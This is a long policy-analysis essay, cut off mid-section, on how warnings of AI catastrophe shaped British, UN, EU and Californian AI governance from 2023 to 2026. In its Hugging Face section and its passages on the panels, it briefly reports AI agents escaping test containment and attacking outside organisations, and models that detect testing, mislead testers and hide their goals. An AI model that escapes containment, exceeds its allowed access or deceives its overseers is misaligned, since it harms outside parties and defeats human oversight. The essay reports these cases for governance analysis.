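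In April, before the extinction statement, ministers had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, mainly to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. In June Sunak put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Two months earlier Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow their race towards "God-like AI", and under him the taskforce concentrated on safety. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, and Matt Clifford, another investor, helped to organise the summit. In September *Politico* reported that people linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the research on AI catastrophe, had gained influence over the government's plans.

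In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He also quoted the extinction statement, announced an AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The warnings had probably changed his priorities, and the company heads' signatures made them harder to dismiss, but he kept to the March decision against a new law. He was also motivated by wanting Britain to attract AI companies and lead the international discussion.

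### Bletchley and the AI Security Institute

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported an international scientific report on AI safety. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models, but the agreement was not binding.

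The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test, for example, whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether users can get around the safeguards. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to emphasise crime and national security. Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, argues for legislation in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) and calls the change "not helpful" to public trust.

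By 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI (the most capable models), for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. Because the money has several purposes, the institute will receive only part of it.

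AISI has no statutory powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's research but stresses that it is not a regulator. Companies can refuse to show AISI a new model before release and need not tell it about incidents. If AISI and a company assess a model differently, AISI cannot make the company act.

### Why the institute lasted and the bill did not appear

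Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July but did not list a bill. The *Guardian* reported in 2025 that ministers had first delayed a bill to stay in step with Donald Trump's administration, and later wanted a wider one that also dealt with copyright. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that the government had described the bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out existing systems such as ChatGPT. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, peers were still discussing what an AI bill should cover, and one proposed that a committee of both Houses take evidence on it first (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

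Keeping the institute was much easier than passing a law. Sunak had created it without an Act of Parliament, so Starmer only had to continue its funding. It gave ministers information they would otherwise have had to get from the companies, and the companies had little reason to object to tests they could refuse. A law would have imposed duties on firms based mostly in the United States, at a time when the government wanted American investment. The institute may also have reduced the pressure for a law by showing that some companies would cooperate voluntarily.

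### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is an NGO that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In autumn 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians to ask for meetings, though it had no contacts among them. Two of its staff usually attended each meeting, where they explained why many experts feared human extinction from AI and asked the politician to sign a public statement. The statement said that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and called on the government to introduce the regulation it had promised.

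Parliamentary staff and MPs warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez, who gave the briefings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. After one parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began suggesting practical steps earlier in the conversation.

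By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. About 42 per cent were with MPs' offices, 35 per cent with peers' offices, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By 5 May the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Almost half of the politicians who attended a meeting and had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. Emails from the public were less productive, with more than 10,000 winning an estimated five to ten supporters.

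lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and rated it among the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose. Their comparison is also unfair to the Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law. They list its 412 signatures against a period of three and a half years, but Friends of the Earth collected them in about 18 months, so it recruited MPs much faster than ControlAI did. It had far more staff, however, and a parliamentary motion is easier to sign than a warning about extinction.

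In the same comparison, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI did brief officials at the prime minister's office and, according to its *Campaign Statement* page, gave them a full draft bill.

### What followed in Parliament

The Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment he had drafted with the group's help to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it.

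On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that ControlAI wrote the bill, and that such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, secured the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

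ControlAI put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda within two years, and its part in this is well documented. It has not yet changed the law. Its supporters have moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban, which the government is less likely to accept.

### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some AI safety advocates argued in 2026 that the main obstacle to safer AI had become a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. Researchers already know of fairly cheap precautions, such as incident reporting, that most governments have not required. These advocates say that few senior policymakers have had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Many officials know about deepfakes and cyberattacks but have not considered that people could lose control of an AI system. One meeting seldom changes a mind, so the advocates want officials to hear the same warning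 repeatedly from people who do not work together.

ControlAI's results partly support them. If almost half of uncommitted politicians will sign after one meeting, many had probably not considered the danger. But politicians who agree to a meeting are likely to be more open to the argument than those who refuse. The government also rejected Sobel's bill after ControlAI had briefed Downing Street, so ignorance was not the only obstacle at that level. Ministers also had to consider relations with Washington and the economic benefits they expected from AI.

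Technical research also seems to have mattered more in Britain than this argument implies. The warning that the prime minister read to MPs in November 2026 came from AISI, whose staff had spent three years testing models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a model that can act on its own over many steps, had escaped from a secure test area and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent had reportedly been outside the test area for a week before OpenAI noticed, and by then someone had already told the FBI about the attack.

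Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who was leading ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, said the attack should lead to "urgent action". But it evidently did not dominate British news at first. She told *Fortune* that she "could not believe how far down I had to scroll" to find reports of it (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

The break-in was a focusing event, especially for people who already worried about AI. It did not create an emergency for Britain, and much of what Parliament did next had begun earlier. Sobel had proposed the shutdown powers four months before the break-in, and ControlAI had signed up 125 supporters by May. The break-in gave the campaigners a current example just as Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, was settling his priorities. He had already given his AI minister the right to attend Cabinet.

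Late November was closer to an emergency. Attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools, and Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that his AI minister advised people to open a second bank account. The review of government cyber defences that Burnham ordered was therefore an emergency measure. His proposals on self-improving AI were not, because they concerned a future danger and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

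### The committees' demands and the Manchester Compact

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed an AI bill and a single independent regulator with power to punish companies. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions. Its proposals would require prior approval for some high-risk systems and ban a few uses. Ministers had two months to answer the 20 recommendations (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). Sobel also chaired this committee, so its report and his bill were not entirely independent signs of political concern.

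The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on frontier AI. Its report of 18 November identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any legal right to examine models, any requirement to report incidents and any power to stop a release.

AISI's directors, who by then included Sunak's former adviser de Zoete, wrote to Burnham on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this highly uncertain. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

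Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and called for an international agreement that he named the Manchester Compact. He proposed four principles:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
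4. AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass its cybersecurity bill but did not promise an AI bill.

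Burnham was unusually specific about who had influenced him. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he says his intervention came from AISI and from conversations with company heads and other world leaders. Some people in the laboratories had told him that "intervention is needed". He also gave Sunak, a Conservative, credit for founding AISI, though giving it gained him nothing politically. Liam Byrne thought the four principles echoed his committee's November report. The AISI letter arrived only a day before the hearing, so it probably strengthened a decision that Burnham had largely made already.

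### Critics of the warnings

Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have objected that warnings of extinction help AI companies, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and one that helps write the rules can make them hard for smaller rivals to meet. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the social effects of AI, replied that the March 2023 letter ignored harm AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. More than 100 organisations and individuals called the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity" because it gave too little attention to people already affected by AI and too much influence to large companies.

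The companies benefited from the Bletchley summit, gaining regular access to the prime minister and a testing system that they could leave at any time. Burnham also consulted the heads of the companies that a new law would regulate. But many of the scientists who gave warnings had little to gain. Hinton left Google before speaking out, and in September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Coxon insisted that the fear of extinction inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The former minister Darren Jones argued that governments should regulate AI whether or not the claims were hype.

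There is less evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about extinction made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, however, not the choices of ministers, who have limited time and must decide which bills to introduce. Labour's promised bill covered only the most powerful models, which suggests that the critics were partly right about legislation. But in Parliament, Sobel pursued both causes in the same week.

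### The institute, the bill and the compact under the four tests

The decision to found the institute passes the first test, because in 2023 the warnings were about future systems and AI had not caused an emergency. The Manchester Compact also addresses a future danger, but the cyberattacks of November 2026 made it easier for Burnham to get attention for it.

AISI passes the second test because it has funding, although its work is not binding. The Bletchley Declaration, the companies' promises and the compact fail because they are neither binding nor funded. Britain's AI bill cannot pass the test because the government has not introduced the bill.

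AISI counts as durable on the third test because it survived a change of governing party in 2024 and another change of prime minister in 2026. But Labour supported it from the start, and a future government could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

Both 2023 and 2026 do fairly well on the fourth test. Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he announced the institute. He had chosen a man who had published his own warning to lead the taskforce that became the institute. Burnham named his advisers and published their letter. In both years, the experts with the most influence on the prime minister worked for the government or ran the AI companies. ControlAI's effect is easiest to trace among backbench MPs and peers.

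## International scientific panels on AI

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety. Since then, the United Nations has set up a panel, and the European Union has appointed experts to help it enforce the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. All three advise governments on advanced AI and its dangers, but only the EU's experts can require an official body to make a formal decision in response.

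### Who appoints, approves and responds

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. He and his co-writers published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate people to an advisory group that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report contains. In late 2025 they issued two short updates, because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up.

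The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members for three years, over American objections. The members serve as individuals, and their reports do not need government approval. The panel describes its preliminary report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

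The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once ran the Cambridge centre that published the guide to lobbying on existential risk.

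| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | UN General Assembly | European Commission |
| Who approves the text | The writers | The panel, by broad consensus | The panel; an alert needs a majority |
| How often it reports | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with shorter briefs | When the need arises |
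| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office, if it receives an alert |

Bengio leads the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and appears on the European Commission's list of EU panel members. Governments should therefore not treat agreement among the three bodies as three independent opinions. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, which makes him an advocate in Pielke's sense, although the UN panel's mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do. The UN panel's other 39 members limit his influence over its text.

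### What the UN panel concluded

The preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers both benefits and risks. One example of a benefit is a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme worked because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified. The panel found conflicting evidence on employment. Employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

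The panel was most worried that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and some have misled their testers. No scientific method can guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. The panel concluded that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

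Few countries can do much about this alone. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

The panel called the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel thought governments could reduce the problem by having outsiders test models, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and by tracking how models behave after release. It did not say how much evidence should be enough, a question that a panel with a strictly scientific mandate cannot easily settle for governments. The US Congress settled that question itself for CFCs in 1977.

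Avoiding politics also has drawbacks. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defined AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. He compares this with earlier OECD and EU definitions and finds that developers have gradually disappeared from the definitions. He admits that elsewhere the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, which weakens his complaint. But legislators often copy definitions, so the wording may matter more than the panel intended.

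### The Geneva dialogue

The panel must present its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held in Geneva on 6–7 July. At the launch a few days earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a UN press release that the findings were now "impossible to set aside".

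This praise is weak evidence of what governments thought, because it came from the UN itself, and Gill's office coordinates the panel's secretariat. Governments had no duty to answer the report, in Geneva or later, so they could easily set it aside. The report also had competition from the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency and a group of political and business leaders announced on the day of the launch. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* reported that the commission's co-chairs would be Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce.

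### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the EU panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allows the panel to issue one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also classify equally capable models as having systemic risk.

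The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, without a request from the Commission.
2. A majority of the whole panel must vote for it, which at present means 31 of the 60 members. The alert has to name a contact at the company and explain the facts and the reasons for concern.
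3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received that information.
4. The Office either takes action under the Act or closes the alert. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. If the Office acts, three panel members advise it on the measures.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the possible measures as demands for documents, evaluations by the Office itself and requests for corrective steps. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic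 risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce the danger, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

The experts cannot order any of this. The panel's opinions are normally public, but the rules are unclear on whether its alerts are too. The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information. Britain's Climate Change Committee is in a stronger position in this respect, because the government must respond to its annual reports to Parliament.

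The panel may also struggle to gather enough evidence. A member in charge of a task who wants a company's documents needs the support of a third of the panel and must show that the work is impossible without the documents. The AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the same task may see the documents, so most people voting on an alert would not have read them. The Commission pays experts for tasks the AI Office requested, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

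### Whether the EU panel has used its power

There is no public record of the AI Act scientific panel issuing a qualified alert. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention one. The panel may have issued one confidentially, but this seems unlikely because members were still deciding what their first projects should cover.

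The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to both companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

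An alert would have added little here, because the AI Office was already acting. The power to issue alerts matters more when the Office has missed a danger or would rather not act on it, but no such case has yet become public.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Some of the agents escaped while their developers were still testing them, and it is unclear whether the Act applies to a model at that stage. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were disputing the Act's scope. If the Act does not apply, an alert about such a model might achieve nothing, however good its evidence.

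Martino Lena argues that even where the law clearly applies, companies still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She wants them to disclose those choices in a standard public format. On 16 November, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group recommended that Europe build up its own capacity to evaluate AI, independently of the companies (Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). EU leaders therefore have several official expert groups advising them on the same problem.

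### How far to copy the IPCC

Like the IPCC, the UN panel reviews existing research and avoids policy recommendations, but governments do not approve its text. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations to create the panel, describes a dispute over governments' role. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and some way for governments to guide the panel's administration. Rich countries opposed anything that might let governments influence the panel.

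Government involvement has given the IPCC's reports authority but has also let a few countries delay them. Oweke thinks a panel needs some connection with governments to stay relevant, but loses credibility if they interfere too much.

The IPCC's slowness is the best argument against copying it closely. Its reporting cycle takes six or seven years, and the equivalent biodiversity body's takes three. The UN panel produced its preliminary report within about four months of its first meeting. On 21 September it published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, roughly two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping the attack did not show that people could reliably control AI agents. The panel blamed both poor basic security and training methods that can lead agents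 to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

The panel gave up some checking to work this fast. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after the preliminary report. This trade-off seems reasonable for an account of a recent incident, provided the panel corrects its mistakes openly. It is riskier for a long-term forecast, because governments may still be using it years later.

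Rishi Bommasani argues that existing bodies collect and summarise evidence but do not establish what the field agrees on. He proposes that researchers do this themselves through NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference, which would run trials of consensus statements modelled partly on the IPCC. He rejects the objections that researchers disagree too much and that policy is not the conference's business.

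A statement on a narrow question, such as whether a particular safety test works, could probably appear within months. It would show politicians that a warning came from more than a few famous scientists. But no government would have commissioned it or be obliged to read it, and many researchers at the conference work for AI companies. The UN panel has already had trouble with such conflicts of interest.

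### The dispute over conflicts of interest

When Oweke wrote about the panel in June, four of its 40 members worked mainly for large American technology companies. He doubted that the panel could stay free of the industry's influence, and he criticised the founding resolution for not specifying how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide such rules together, including those on conflicts of interest.

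On 25 September, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. He reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is not an admission that they changed the panel's findings.

The UN had published some relevant information before the allegation. The preliminary report thanks four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund (a private philanthropic fund), and says the panel could not have done its work without them. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, not to UN officials. These safeguards mainly address instructions, but a donor or employer can influence an expert without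 giving any.

Nothing in the panel's published findings suggests that it was lenient with the companies. Its brief on OpenAI's agents, released four days before Ahmed's article, was severe. But if critics are right that such warnings also advertise the companies' products, a severe report does not settle whether the panel favored the companies.

The EU's rules are stricter. Its panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. These rules exclude people who know from their daily work how companies build and test the newest models. But AI companies, unlike the CFC producers, would gain little from a finding that their products need tighter limits.

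### The three panels under the four tests

Governments decided to create all three bodies before any AI emergency. The Bletchley agreement dates from 2023, the AI Act from 2024 and the UN resolution from 2025, all before the break-in at Hugging Face. The UN panel's September brief and the EU panel's special meeting, however, were responses to incidents.

The panels meet the second test better than their advice does. The EU panel was set up under a binding law. The UN panel has funding, though it depends on donors, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff who run the safety report. But advice from the three has not yet led to any binding measure. The closest result is the AI Office's set of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may lead to enforcement but has not changed what any company is allowed to do. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's voluntary code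 of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but this is evidence of his own influence more than the safety report's.

It is too early to apply the third test. The safety report, the oldest of the three, has continued through a change of governing party in Britain, but it is only three years old. The EU experts' terms end in 2028 and the UN experts' in 2029.

On the fourth test, there is good evidence that experts helped create the UN panel. A UN advisory body recommended one in 2024, in *Governing AI for Humanity*, and governments committed to the idea that September. For the EU panel, the Commission has confirmed that the experts contributed to its questions. No comparable official record links the findings of the UN panel or the safety report to a government's decision.

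## California's frontier AI law: a veto, an expert group and a statute

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill on the same subject by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. In between, experts Newsom had appointed published a report on how the state should govern frontier AI. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom, so its rules matter well beyond the state.

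### SB 1047

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The three sponsors of SB 1047 were Economic Security California, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the NGO behind the 2023 extinction statement. A press release from the California State Senate listed comments on the bill, starting with those of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

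The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and computing power costing more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the rules on which models were covered.

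Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Critics said that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from releasing models openly, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to make the rules. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener accepted some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In August the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

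### The veto

Newsom (2024) raised two main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. It would also apply strict standards regardless of how people used a model, even for basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

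The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have, disclose and follow a safety policy. This fairly describes much of the bill but understates its ban on risky releases and its penalties.

Newsom asked three people to lead a group that would propose better safeguards. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. Supporters of the bill therefore had some reason to expect an unfavorable report.

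### The working group's report

The group published a draft of its report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued neither for nor against any particular bill. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed the consensus statements at NeurIPS, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Bengio was an outside reviewer of the draft, so Li's side of the argument was not the only one represented.

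The expert group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that AI companies know the most about their own models, so the state should make them publish what they know and let outsiders check it. An index had given major developers an average score of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks. The group also drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had kept evidence of harm from the public, but added that AI companies did not necessarily have the same motives.

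The experts took a broader view of evidence than the veto message might suggest. They thought governments could act on modelling, simulations and tests designed to make an AI system fail, without waiting for actual harm. They also found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In May 2025 Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons of mass destruction.

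More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Universities, businesses and NGOs each sent at least a quarter of the comments. Some objected that AI companies were much more cooperative than tobacco companies had been. Others wanted clearer definitions of a reportable incident, or doubted that the state had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. Commenters disagreed about using computing power to decide which models to regulate, though everyone who raised the subject admitted that the measure had serious flaws.

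In response, the group strengthened its criticism of rules based only on computing power and advised starting with a narrow definition of incidents, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports. It also discussed whether compulsory disclosure might violate the constitutional right to free speech. It rejected many of the other criticisms. The report summarised the comments without naming who sent them, so readers cannot tell from it which changes a company had asked for. Some organisations published their own comments, including the AI Alliance, an industry and research coalition, in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

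### The two bills and the report compared

Wiener had begun 2025 with a modest version of SB 53, which the Senate passed 37 to 0. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he added rules for AI developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given him the "green light". The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it, the working group's advice, and SB 53 as Newsom signed it. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the signed text.

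| | SB 1047 | Working group | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Do not rely on computing power alone; avoid general measures of company size | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations; more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Liability | Damages, court orders, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training computation (30% for repeat violations) | No recommendation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
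| Testing | Compulsory before release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish test results; protect outside researchers who test models | Publish summaries of any risk assessments; no compulsory tests or ban on release |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Encourage third-party evaluation | Developers explain how they use outside evaluators |
| Safety frameworks | Publish, with some details removed | Publish safety practices | Large developers publish, with some details removed |
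| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | To the state emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider including contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees responsible for safety risks, including when the danger breaks no law |

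The difference in penalties is larger than it looks. Every model covered by SB 1047 would have cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. However, that penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### What the law took from the experts

SB 53 begins with a list of findings, several of them taken almost word for word from the report's main principles. One sentence, on rewarding good safety practices, is identical. The working group had also called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information "key instruments to increase transparency". Legislators kept this sentence but removed third-party evaluations from it.

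The report also influenced at least two provisions of the law. Developers must report serious incidents and members of the public may do so, as the experts recommended. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year on which developers the law should cover. The department must consider three things that Bommasani and colleagues had listed: how early a company can know that the rules apply, how easily anyone can measure this, and whether outsiders can check it.

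But the legislators did not follow the group's advice on which companies to regulate. The experts had warned that a small company could build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with great influence. SB 53 imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislators admitted in the law's findings that smaller companies might pose a catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need another law.

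Most of the other provisions are older than the working group. SB 1047 already required published safety protocols and incident reports, protected whistleblowers, and planned a public computing centre called CalCompute. The sponsors and Wiener had written these provisions, and the experts later gave legislators better reasons to keep them.

### What Wiener dropped

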